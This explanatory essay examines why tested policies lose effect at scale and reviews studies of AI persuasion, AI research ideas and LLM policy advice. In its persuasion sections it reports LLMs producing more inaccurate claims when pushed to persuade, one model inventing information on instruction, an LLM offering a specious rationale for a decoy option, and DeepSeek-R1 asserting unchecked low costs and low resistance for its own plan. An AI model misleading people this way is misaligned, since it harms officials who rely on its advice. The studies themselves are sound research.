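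The deal did not cover the teachers in the trial. But those in the ministry's arm were two and a half times as likely to feel that the union was fighting for them, although they were no more likely to join its strike. Bold and colleagues argue that the two groups interpreted the same contract differently. A fixed-term contract encourages effort only if the teacher believes it will end. Teachers could believe this of World Vision, but they had less reason to believe it of a ministry that was negotiating permanent jobs for 18,000 similar teachers.

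Two further findings support this reading. In the ministry's schools, the programme's effect was 0.29 SD lower where the teacher had been in contact with the union, and 0.26 SD lower where one of the 18,000 worked in the same school. World Vision's schools showed neither pattern. The researchers estimate that the political fight explains about half the gap between the two arms. The evidence is suggestive because it rests on correlations among about a hundred teachers, and one of the paper's referees proposed another explanation, that teachers on low pay may resent it more when the same employer pays their colleagues better. The ministry's teachers were no more likely than World Vision's to end up with a permanent job, so if the researchers are right, a mistaken belief was enough to weaken the programme.

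The earlier trial in western Kenya could not have revealed any of this because, as with California's smaller classes, the policy's size created the problem. A union has little reason to fight over a small number of teachers in one region, but 18,000 teachers is nearly one for every school in the country.

### The best design under one organisation was a poor one under the other

The researchers also varied the programme's details at random. Some teachers earned $121 a month and others $67. In some schools a committee of parents and staff hired and paid the teacher, while in others officials outside the school did so. Half the committees got training in how to supervise the teacher. Higher pay and training worked best together, but the right way to hire depended on who was running the programme. These are the effects among schools that had both high pay and a trained committee:

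| Who hired and paid the teacher | World Vision | Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| School committee | 0.81 SD | 0.11 SD |
| Officials outside the school | 0.16 SD | 0.53 SD |

The version of the programme that worked best for World Vision had little effect when the ministry ran it, so copying it exactly would have achieved little. J-PAL's *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning* suggests that a large and complex ministry needed central control to get things done consistently, while the charity could rely on local oversight. Each figure in the table comes from about four schools, so the effect sizes are very uncertain. Still, the 0.53 SD figure is a reason not to conclude that the Kenyan government was incapable of running such a programme.

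### Copying the form without the function

Kenya's national programme resembled the one that had worked. It put 18,000 extra teachers into schools on fixed-term contracts, with slightly better pay than the best in the pilot. But the ministry left out the training for school committees, which was slow and expensive. It also made the two-year contracts non-renewable, so teachers could not extend their stay by doing well. The closest match in the pilot was a version with high pay, central hiring and no training. In the few schools where the ministry ran that version, pupils scored 0.25 SD lower than pupils with no extra teacher, though with so few schools the difference could be chance. Bold and colleagues have no data on what the national programme's teachers achieved.

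Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, who study why governments struggle to carry out their own policies, use the term "isomorphic mimicry" for adopting the outward form of a successful institution without doing what makes it successful. They compare this to harmless snakes that have the markings of venomous ones. A government can pass a model procurement law or open an anti-corruption office, and donors may reward it before the office has investigated anybody, because outsiders can check that an office exists much more easily than they can check that it works.

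Kenya's school inspections show that an agency can have the right structure without doing its job. On paper, the ministry had a directorate for monitoring teachers, and district officials were supposed to visit every school routinely. Yet about a quarter of civil-service teachers were absent at the time of the researchers' first survey, and Kenya's anti-corruption commission estimated that the payroll included 32,000 "ghost" teachers, 14% of the total. Someone who read only the organisation chart would have thought the ministry could supervise contract teachers well. LLMs add to this hazard because they readily draft documents such as statutes and organisation charts, which are the easiest part of a successful agency to copy.

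Political scientists David Dolowitz and David Marsh describe three ways that borrowing a policy from another government can go wrong. In uninformed transfer, the borrower does not know enough about how the policy works in its original setting. In incomplete transfer, the borrower leaves out something that the policy's success depended on. In inappropriate transfer, the borrower overlooks economic, social or political differences between the two places. Kingsland's rule about a heavy industrial zone that the city does not have is a small example of inappropriate transfer.

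Kenya's national programme was an incomplete transfer, and better information might not have prevented it. The earlier trial in western Kenya had already shown the value of training school committees, and the ministry was a partner in a pilot testing this again. An LLM that can read the whole published record should make it rarer for governments to copy a policy without knowing which parts matter. It can do much less when a government knows which parts matter but drops them because they are expensive or because an election or a union is pressing it to act quickly.

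### Why published effects are often too large

Even an adviser who chooses the right place and implementer may promise too much, because the original study overestimated the effect. The clearest evidence comes from nudges, which are small changes, such as a simpler letter or a timely reminder, that encourage people to act without forcing or paying them. Governments around the world have set up more than 200 teams to design them.

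Two of the largest nudge teams in the United States, one working with federal agencies and the other mostly with cities, gave researchers the results of all their trials, including the disappointing ones. Their nudges included a letter encouraging members of the armed forces to re-enrol in a savings plan and a postcard asking residents to bring their homes up to code. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compares 126 of these trials, which covered 23 million people, with nudge trials in academic journals. The working-paper version (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) gives more detail on the two groups of trials.

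| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| People | about 505,000 | over 23 million |
| Median number of people who received a given nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Average share who acted without a nudge | 26.0% | 17.2% |
| Average effect of a nudge | 8.7 percentage points | 1.4 percentage points |

The average effect in the journals was about six times as large as in the nudge units' trials. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference, or 5 of the 7.3 percentage points, to selective publication, which small samples made worse. Striking results are more likely to be published, because a journal may reject a trial that found nothing or the researchers may never write it up. In the journal papers, results that had just reached statistical significance outnumbered those that had just missed it by more than four to one, an imbalance that did not appear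 in the nudge units' complete records.

Small samples can make published effects look larger than they are. The typical journal trial was big enough to detect an effect of 6.3 points four times out of five, the usual standard for reliable detection. That implies a standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, of about 2.25 points (6.3 divided by 2.8). A result is significant at the usual level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here is 4.4 points. If the nudge's real effect is 1.4 points, the trial will usually miss it, and any significant positive result will be one that chance has raised to at least 4.4 points, more than three times the real effect. If journals print only the significant results, every positive effect they report from trials of this size will be too large, even if every researcher is honest.

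The nudge units' trials could reliably detect an effect of 0.8 points, so the same threshold for them is about 0.6 points. If the real effect is 1.4 points, a trial's estimate will nearly always exceed that threshold without being inflated by chance.

Most of the remaining difference comes from the nudges themselves. Academics more often spoke to people in person, whereas the government teams usually had to use letters and emails, and reported that their institutions kept them further from their preferred designs. Academics do not seem to be better at inventing nudges, since the federal team's trials had an average effect of 1.0 points whether or not university researchers were directly involved.

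*Scaling Nudges*, an analysis of 123 trials and two large experiments on COVID-19 vaccination, has since proposed other reasons for the gap. It found smaller effects among people who were already unlikely to act and in studies that defined the outcome broadly. The definition matters because a text message might persuade people to get vaccinated at a city clinic when they would otherwise have gone to a pharmacy. A study that counts only the clinic's vaccinations would report a success, even though the message did not increase the total number of people vaccinated.

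LLMs are trained largely on published text, but 87% of the nudge-unit trials that DellaVigna and Linos collected had never appeared in a working paper or journal. If an LLM's predictions were based on every journal article about nudges, taken at face value, they would be six times the effect that government agencies get, even for a city similar to the one where the nudge was tested.

Human experts also overestimate how well nudges work. DellaVigna and Linos asked people to guess the average effect in the nudge units' trials, and the median guess was 4 percentage points. People who designed nudges for a living were much more accurate, with a median guess of 1.95 points, presumably because they had seen many nudges fail.

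An LLM need not repeat the error, because the comparison between journals and nudge units has been in print since 2020. A good system could cite it and lower its forecast accordingly. The right reduction will vary, though. The 70% figure applies to nudges and may not hold for school programmes or policing.

The smaller effect was still real. An average increase of 1.4 points across 126 trials is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it was 8% more than what people did without the nudge. Rewording a letter that an agency already sends costs almost nothing. If the letter goes to a million people, 1.4 points means 14,000 more of them renew their savings plan or pay a bill on time. A city that was promised 8.7 points and got 1.4 might decide the policy had failed and abandon something worth keeping.

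### Three trials of AI tutors

Schools deciding whether to buy AI tutors face a similar problem with evidence that is only months old. Three randomised trials reported in 2026 produced three different results.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in 12 schools in Sierra Leone, where teachers used Google's AI in half their maths lessons for eight weeks. In *One Click Away* (2026), Oreopoulos and Low followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. Pupils there who were behind in maths practised on Khan Academy, an online learning site, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues gave some instructors at a large American university an AI assistant for their course websites.

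| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | US university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 in grades 7 and 8 | Pupils in remedial maths, grades 6 to 8 | 2,379 undergraduates |
| How they used the AI | In pairs, in lessons their teacher planned and led | In remedial sessions, if they chose to ask it for help | Whenever they liked, if at all |
| Compared with | Ordinary maths lessons | Ordinary remedial sessions, often with other software | The same or similar courses without the assistant |
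| Effect | +0.26 SD in maths | +0.06 to +0.08 SD in maths per school year | −0.37 SD in final grades |

A minister who asked whether AI tutors work could truthfully get any of these three numbers in reply, but they measure different things. The products, the students' ages and what the researchers counted as learning all differed. In Sierra Leone, an outside firm set the maths tests, while the university trial used course grades, which also depend on how each instructor marks.

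The biggest difference was in the amount of use. In Sierra Leone, 69% of the students in the AI classrooms completed the 12 hours the researchers had asked for. Google, which makes the product, and Fab AI call the programme "not a technological fix" and give much of the credit to the teachers, who wrote the lessons. The effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations, and students who were already good at maths gained the most.

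In a Tennessee trial, nearly every pupil tried Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, but the typical pupil sent it no messages on two-thirds of practice days and ignored it in most sessions in which they made a mistake. The gains were about the same as those Khan Academy produces without AI. The trial cannot isolate the tutor's effect because most of the schools also used other practice software in their comparison classes.

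The university result is the most puzzling because, as Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, only about 15% of the students with access to the assistant ever used it. If those students had caused the entire drop of 0.37 SD, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 SD, which is hard to believe. Either access affected students in some other way, or the two groups of instructors differed for reasons unrelated to AI, which could easily happen by chance with 30 instructors. The estimate across all the courses, −0.29 SD, was not significant at the 5% level.

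University students can benefit from AI in other circumstances. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), researchers encouraged instructors to build whatever AI tools they thought would help their own classes, and the 7,200 students' results in supervised exams improved. The trial did not compare these tools with a standard one, so it is unclear whether the instructors' local knowledge explains the improvement. Instructors in the trial by Liu and colleagues could also adapt their assistant by switching it from giving answers to guiding students towards them, but only two had it set that way at the end of term.

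*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) concludes from a separate experiment that an AI tutor's value depends on a structure that gets students to learn from their mistakes. This fits the pattern in Sierra Leone and Tennessee, and it would make the teacher's lesson plan a support factor. A school system that bought the software because of the Sierra Leone trial but skipped the teacher training would be copying only part of what the trial tested.

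### Policies that kept their effect

The effects of nudges shrink much less between journal and government trials than the headline comparison suggests. When DellaVigna and Linos looked only at the journal trials with large samples, the effect was around 1 percentage point, about the same as in the nudge units. This is an imperfect test because the nudges in the two groups were not identical. Still, a reworded letter should keep its effect when sent to more people, because the letter stays the same, the agency already has the addresses and envelopes, and it needs no new staff and gives existing staff little reason to object.

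Kenya's government has also successfully expanded a tested programme. Bold and colleagues cite its national deworming campaign, which drew on an earlier Kenyan trial, though they report no figures for the campaign's effect. Their explanation of the contract teachers' failure suggests why deworming was easier. Contract teachers were supposed to work harder because they believed their jobs depended on it, but the ministry could not convince them. Deworming tablets work regardless of what people think of the ministry. The researchers also expect fewer such problems with textbooks and school buildings.

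Programmes that depend on people's effort can still work in government schools if somebody supports the staff. In *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal tested Khan Academy in India and found large gains for pupils when schools had supervised support. They argue that learning software often disappoints at scale because teachers have to solve technical problems and rearrange their timetables before they know whether the effort will be worthwhile.

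Contract teachers have also succeeded in conditions closer to those of the Kenyan ministry. In the Andhra Pradesh trial, schools could use their extra teacher as they saw fit, and Bold and colleagues consider the arrangements arguably more like the ministry's arm of their own trial than World Vision's. Scores still rose by about 0.15 SD. A government that wanted to copy the policy would need to find out whether its own payroll ran on time and what its teachers' union intended to do, because it would learn little from knowing only that the policy had worked under a charity and failed under a ministry.

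## Experiments on whether convincing proposals are accurate or work

An official considering contract teachers will probably read an argument for them long before learning whether the ministry pays its staff on time. A persuasive memo would be a good sign if convincing arguments were usually accurate and their plans workable. Several teams have measured how much AI-written arguments change people's opinions, and some also checked the facts. Another team paid experts to carry out research proposals that reviewers had already rated.

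### Why AI-written arguments persuade

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments run at the end of 2022 with 4,829 Americans. Participants rated their support for a policy, such as a carbon tax or a ban on assault weapons, from 0 to 100, then read a short message and rated their support again. Messages written by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, two early OpenAI models, raised support by about 2 to 4 points more than a neutral text on a subject such as the history of skiing. Messages written by members of the public raised it by about the same amount.

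Nearly everyone assumed that a person had written the AI's messages. Even so, readers rated the writers of those messages as better informed, more logical and less angry than the writers of the human ones, and these impressions were associated with larger changes of opinion. Bai and colleagues caution that this kind of analysis cannot establish that the impressions caused the changes. The ratings also measure only how the writers came across, not whether their messages were accurate.

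In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) also checked whether the LLMs' claims were accurate. Their three experiments, run between December 2024 and May 2025, involved 76,977 British adults. Each participant outside the control groups was exposed to one of 19 LLMs, usually in conversation, which was instructed to persuade them of a particular position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the typical version of the LLM moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group that had no such conversation. For GPT-4o, one of the models, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

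Conversation with an AI model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single 200-word message from the same model. An adviser who spends an afternoon discussing an AI-written memo with the chatbot is therefore exposed to a more persuasive format than a minister who only reads the memo.

The researchers varied the LLMs and their instructions at random to see what made them persuasive:

| What changed | Gain in persuasion |
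|---|---|
| A second model picked the most persuasive replies (open models) | 2.3 points |
| The instructions called for facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| The model had used ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points |
| The LLM had information about the person it was talking to | 0.4 points |

The first row is a form of post-training, or further work on a model after its main training on text. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change minds, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. A small model that anyone can download moved opinion by about 6 points without this selection and about 9 with it. Across the study, post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing the instructions raised it by up to 27%.

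Tailoring arguments to each reader made little difference here, although many people worry that AI will persuade this way. Telling the LLM to use psychological techniques, such as appealing to the reader's moral values, worked less well than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. The best predictor of success was the number of checkable claims the LLM made. Each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation between versions.

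### More facts, and less accurate ones

To score accuracy, the researchers had GPT-4o extract every checkable claim from the conversations, 466,769 in all. A version of GPT-4o with web search then checked each claim and scored it from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). Claims that scored above 50 counted as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers separately scored 198 of the messages, and their scores matched GPT-4o's closely, with a correlation of 0.84. All 198 messages came from a single model, so the check is weaker evidence that the scores are reliable for the other 18 models.

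By this measure, 81% of the claims were accurate. But accuracy fell in the versions that persuaded best. Here are the two most persuasive models, with and without the instructions to use facts and evidence:

| | Accurate claims, other instructions | Accurate claims, instructions to use facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

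The instructions asked for plenty of high-quality facts and evidence, roughly what a careful official would request in a policy memo. GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise, and a larger share of them were wrong.

OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o had a similar result. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the LLMs made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across the whole study. A highly persuasive conversation therefore contained roughly six or seven false claims, and an average one contained about one.

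But false claims do not seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not persuade people any better. Another kind of post-training, in which models imitated conversations that had worked well, raised accuracy by nearly 5 points and left persuasiveness about the same. The most likely explanation is that an LLM pushed to produce many facts runs short of accurate ones. An accurate memo can therefore be just as convincing as an inaccurate one, but readers can't judge a memo's accuracy by how convincing they find it.

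*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) also found, in three countries, that models persuaded voters with facts and evidence rather than sophisticated psychological techniques. Some of the claims the models presented as facts were wrong, and models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to a ministry. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants were volunteers on a paid survey site, with no staff to check a claim and nothing to lose if it was false. The researchers instructed the LLMs to persuade, whereas officials usually ask for advice. AI companies have since replaced all of these models, and newer ones may be more accurate. Within the study, however, newer models were not always more accurate. The share of claims that were inaccurate was about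 13 percentage points higher for GPT-4.5 than for GPT-3.5, which was released more than two years earlier.

This test rates each claim separately, so even a perfect score would leave out much of what a policymaker needs to know. The trial results that led Zimbabwe to adopt its HIV treatment would have scored close to 100.

### Labels, and advice that corrects a mistake or justifies it

One proposed safeguard is to tell readers that an AI wrote the text. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested this on 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Everyone read a message by GPT-4o supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing.

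Support rose by 9.7 points on average after people read the message. Nearly 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, but the label did not significantly affect how far they changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they would share it. The AI label reduced the effect by an estimated 1 point compared with the human label, and the data are consistent with anything from a 2.9-point reduction to a slight increase. Older participants, however, moved about 3 points less when they thought the author was an AI.

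Earlier studies had conflicting results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people rated arguments as less persuasive when they were labelled as coming from an AI, especially when compared with arguments attributed to a human expert. But people can call an argument weak and still shift towards its conclusion, and Gallegos and colleagues measured that shift. They chose little-discussed policies on which few people had firm views. Officials often face that kind of question, although an official who has worked on data centres for years might react differently. A city could have good reasons to require labels on AI-written memos, such as recording who drafted what, but the Gallegos experiment gives little reason to expect that labels would make readers more sceptical.

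Persuasion can also be useful if it moves people away from a mistake. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), which began as the British government's nudge unit, tested this in August 2025. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 3,793 British and American adults made a series of small decisions, each designed to trigger a well-known bias. Some participants decided alone. Others could consult an LLM based on Google's Gemini, and one of these groups had to send it at least one message before answering.

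In one scenario, a volunteer has booked a hotel room for a club meeting, but the local library offers a better room for free. The money spent on the hotel should not affect the choice, since it is gone either way. Among people without AI, the share who stuck with the hotel was 29 percentage points higher when the volunteer had paid $300 rather than $30. Among those who had to consult the LLM, the difference was 16 points.

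A second scenario tested whether people judge a decision only by how it turned out. A taxi driver takes the route that is less often late, gets stuck behind a truck anyway, and has to choose a route for the next trip. Without AI, the share of people choosing the worse route was 32 percentage points higher after this trip than after one that had gone well. With AI, it was 10 points higher. Governments make the same mistake when they abandon a sound programme after one bad year.

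The third result went in the opposite direction. Participants chose between an online magazine subscription for $59 and a print-and-online bundle for $125. Half of them also saw a print-only offer for $125, which gave them less than the bundle for the same price. Shops add such "decoys" to make the bundle look like a bargain. The decoy had this effect only on participants who consulted the LLM, not on those who decided alone.

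BIT's researchers are not sure why, but their tests of the LLM suggest an explanation. Without the decoy, its advice treated the $125 price as a trick and favoured the cheap subscription. With the decoy, its advice correctly explained that the print-only offer was there to push people towards the bundle, then recommended the bundle as the most logical choice. Each answer sounds reasonable until someone compares the two, and no participant saw both. Policy memos often present three options, one of them plainly weak, so an official could easily be in the same position.

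BIT concludes that AI can slow people down before a hasty choice but can also supply "a specious rationale for an unsound choice". The sizes of these effects are less certain than they look, because the AI made the survey slower and only 70% of those who had to consult it finished, compared with 94% of those without AI. The people who stayed may have been more patient or more willing to take advice. When participants later faced similar decisions without the LLM, they did no better than people who had never used it.

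### What happened when experts carried the ideas out

None of these participants had to carry out a policy or live with it, and neither do experts who rate AI policy advice on paper. A trial of AI business advice in Kenya, however, did measure the advice's results. The most direct comparison of how proposals look on paper with how they turn out comes from computer science.

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) started with research ideas from an earlier study, some by human experts and some by an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. All of them proposed new ways to get better answers from LLMs, for example with fewer errors or less social bias. Expert reviewers who did not know where each idea came from had scored the AI's ideas higher than the human experts' ideas.

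The team then recruited 43 researchers to carry out one idea each. They could choose a topic but were assigned an idea at random, without being told whether it came from a person or an AI. Twenty-four received an AI idea and 19 a human one. On average, each spent 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could adjust details of the experiments but not the central method. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

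| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before and after | AI ideas, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 → 4.9 | 5.8 → 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 → 4.5 | 5.7 → 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 → 4.8 | 6.0 → 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 → 4.0 | 5.4 → 3.4 |

Between plan and finished paper, the AI ideas lost about 2 points overall, while the human ideas lost 0.6. Reviewers may judge finished papers more harshly than plans, but that would affect both groups, and the difference between the drops is too large to attribute to chance. The human ideas finished ahead on every measure, but with only 43 projects, that lead could be luck. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their advantage, not that they ended up worse.

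Individual projects' scores on paper were also, in most cases, only weakly related to their scores after they were carried out. Among the AI ideas, those that reviewers had found more exciting in advance tended to be less exciting once somebody had tried them.

Si and colleagues read the reviewers' comments to find out what had changed. Reviewers of the written ideas had mostly assumed that the method would work and asked how interesting it would be if it did. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but might equally turn out to be useless. Reviewers of the finished projects could look at the results and found, for instance, that an elaborate method for making an LLM more empathetic did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. Another method worked but needed a great deal of computing power. These reviewers also pointed out missing comparisons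 with existing methods and unsuitable measures of success, which hardly anyone had mentioned when reviewing the written ideas.

Some of the plans were also too expensive. One AI idea for making LLMs more sensitive to cultural differences included having native speakers and cultural experts rate the results. A reviewer of the written idea thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried it out had an LLM do the ratings instead, and a later reviewer complained that it was hard to tell whether the method worked without human ratings. Researchers dropped the human ratings in this way from six of the 24 AI ideas and from none of the human ideas. Leaving out those six did not change the main result, so unrealistic plans explain only a small part of the drop.

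Kenya's national contract-teacher programme lost its training for school committees for much the same reason. Readers give a memo credit for recommending training, a full evaluation or a visit to every school, and they have no reason to withdraw it until somebody checks the budget.

The Kenyan trial gave one programme to two different organisations, whereas this study gave ideas from different sources to similar groups of people. Those with AI ideas spent an average of 94 hours on them, compared with 113 for those with human ideas, but reviewers found both groups equally faithful to the original ideas and their code equally good. Conditions were also unusually favourable, with skilled volunteers, money for expenses and a rule against altering the plan. A policy proposal that goes to a ministry can fail for all the reasons these ideas did, and for others, such as late pay or a hostile union.

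Ideas about prompting LLMs are very different from policies on school attendance, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model. Two studies from November 2026 test newer models, though neither carried out the ideas. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six current LLMs propose research using only papers published up to 2025, then compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. Expert reviewers, who did not know which ideas came from AI, found that the AI proposals came closest to the human work in presentation and fell furthest short in their expected chance of success. The comparison is hard for AI because the human ideas had already been good enough for someone to finish and publish.

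The other study, Hall and Myers's *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (2026), is in political economy, a field much closer to public policy. It compared AI's research plans with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly did not choose better questions. Better study design could help a government that already knows what it wants to find out. But in the mayor's office, nobody has yet asked why children are missing school, and choosing the question is harder than designing the study.

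### Whether an LLM can pick out the better proposal

An office that cannot test every idea might ask a second LLM to choose between them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well LLMs make such choices about AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them. The final test contains 92 pairs in which one researcher strongly preferred one proposal to the other. An LLM gets a pair right if it picks the proposal the researcher preferred.

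The highest-scoring model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Guessing would get 50%, and the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. No other model was clearly better than chance. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, even though both were among the leaders on tests of other kinds of work. With only 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about 10 points, so the ranking is unreliable.

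Two of the models' weaknesses would matter in an office. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated confidence by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much credit to proposals that neatly answered the question they were written for, despite being instructed not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. If this bias carries over to policy, an LLM reviewing the attendance memo would tend to rate it too highly for answering the mayor's question, whether or not that was the right question. Both weaknesses are easy to check for by swapping the order of the proposals and hiding the question.

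The human judgements that TASTE uses as its standard are not very reliable either. The researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, when the team counted only confident judgements, and to 77% when it also excluded close calls. The researchers had about six minutes to read and score each proposal and four more for discussion. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

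Nobody has carried out the proposals in the 92 pairs, so an LLM that disagreed with the researchers may sometimes have been right. This is a real possibility because the reviewers in Si and colleagues' study were also experts, and their scores for written proposals predicted little about how well the proposals worked when carried out.

AI does much better when it can see results. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts at choosing which experiments to run. The best system beats the experts when it can see what happened and try again. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tests judgement partway through long computer tasks, where the record shows which of two directions turned out better. A model trained to make these choices then advised a second model on new tasks, and the second model's success rate rose from 14.6% to 33.7%.

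These systems can repeatedly try something, see it fail and try something else, but governments rarely can. Kenya's education ministry did not even wait for the results of its own pilot.

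## How AI policy advice compares with expert judgement

When nobody can test a proposal first, officials usually ask experts. Several research teams have compared LLMs' policy advice with the judgement of academics, charity workers, caseworkers and legislators. The models did well in some of these studies, but nearly all the studies measured whether experts agreed with the advice or approved of it, and the experts often disagreed with one another.

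### Detailed plans that neglect cost and resistance

Ke, Zhou and Zhao (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?*, used ten papers from a leading Chinese journal on social security, on subjects such as pensions and insurance for delivery riders. They removed each paper's policy recommendations, gave the rest to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 with web search turned off, and asked the two LLMs for new recommendations. Three experts then ranked the human and AI recommendations for each paper without knowing who had written which.

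DeepSeek-R1 came first for nine of the ten papers, and GPT-4o came last for nine. The human researchers usually came second.

DeepSeek-R1's plans were unusually specific. For delivery riders, the human authors proposed flexible contributions to suit irregular incomes. DeepSeek-R1 proposed that riders who earned less than 60% of the local average wage pay pension contributions on 40% to 50% of the usual base. It also set fines for companies that avoided paying, cited German rules on low-paid "mini-jobs", and gave a timetable of more than five years.

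The experts said DeepSeek-R1's proposals had more concrete measures and clearer targets than the human researchers' proposals, but were also more expensive, riskier and more likely to meet resistance. Its plan for delivery riders included its own feasibility assessment, which stated that costs were controllable and resistance would be low. A busy reader could easily assume that someone had checked these claims.

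GPT-4o's advice was vaguer. For families looking after disabled elderly relatives, it recommended more professional carers without mentioning that China was already short of about three million.

Two features of the test may have favoured the AI. The human authors had written in paragraphs and the models in bullet points, so the researchers used DeepSeek-R1 to condense the human text into bullet points. Other experts checked that the meaning had not changed, but condensing a proposal can remove the reasoning behind it. The models also received the human researchers' finished analysis of each problem. In the invented city with the attendance problem, this would be like giving the LLM a study that had already established why children were missing school.

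Ke and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-R1 beat GPT-4o because it had learned from more Chinese material. However, DeepSeek-R1 also works through a problem at length before answering, which GPT-4o does not, so either difference could explain the result. *Can Large Language Models Anticipate Behavioral Responses to Social Policies?* (2026) offers some support for local training. Experts compared explanations of Chinese workers' pension decisions without knowing which model had written them. They chose a model specialised in that subject as the most trustworthy in 48.5% of 324 judgements, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 36.1%. They rated the soundness of the two models' explanations almost equally, at 3.54 and 3.47 out of 5.

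Experts in a study of social care also judged many coherent AI recommendations to be impractical. Edwards, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations*, gave LLMs evidence from British and American reports on care homes, foster care and serious incidents involving children. Experts with experience of government policymaking rated a sample of GPT-4o's recommendations. On a scale from 1 to 3, these averaged about 2.9 for coherence and 2.8 for relevance to the evidence, but the experts considered only about 60% of them "actionable", meaning that an agency could put them into practice. They did not rate the original human recommendations in the same way, so the share of those that were actionable may have been no higher.

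### Experts who disagree with one another

*What Would an LLM Do?* (Le Coz, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the policy choices of six LLMs with those of people who work on homelessness. Each scenario described a dilemma facing a charity and offered four policies. GPT-4.1 wrote nearly all the scenarios and options, which researchers and experts then reviewed. Two experts from each of Barcelona, Johannesburg and South Bend, Indiana, ranked the options in ten scenarios about their own city. Another ten scenarios named no city. The table gives the share of scenarios in which two parties had the same first choice.

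| Scenarios | GPT-4.1 and an expert | Two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 50% | 50% |
| Johannesburg | 55% | 50% |
| South Bend | 50% | 20% |
| No city named | 40% | 33% |

GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts more often than the 25% expected from random choice, and at least as often as they agreed with each other. The differences between cities are unreliable because each city had only ten scenarios, so one changed answer would move the agreement rate between two experts by ten percentage points.

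The LLMs agreed with one another much more than the experts did. Most pairs of models, apart from those that included the smallest, made the same first choice in 70% to 80% of the 160 local scenarios. An official who asks a second chatbot and gets the same answer therefore learns less than one who asks a second expert.

GPT-4.1 also more often chose policies that protected people from immediate danger, while the experts more often chose policies that offered skills training, peer support or a say in decisions. For people living in their vehicles in South Bend, GPT-4.1 favoured a monitored car park and the expert favoured grants to help them move into stable rooms. Both options are defensible, and choosing between them depends partly on the charity's aims.

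When the scenarios named no city, GPT-4.1 agreed with the South Bend expert six times out of ten, but with the Johannesburg expert only twice. Le Coz and colleagues suggest that the model may treat American conditions as normal, but they caution that the two experts may simply have had different philosophies.

They then tested four other models on the Johannesburg scenarios, with and without an instruction to consider the local context. With the instruction, the models' answers agreed more often with those of the city's main expert, even when the scenario already described Johannesburg. The instruction did not describe local conditions, so the models seem to have had relevant information that they did not otherwise use. Adding such an instruction to a prompt is easy, but it cannot supply facts that nobody has written down.

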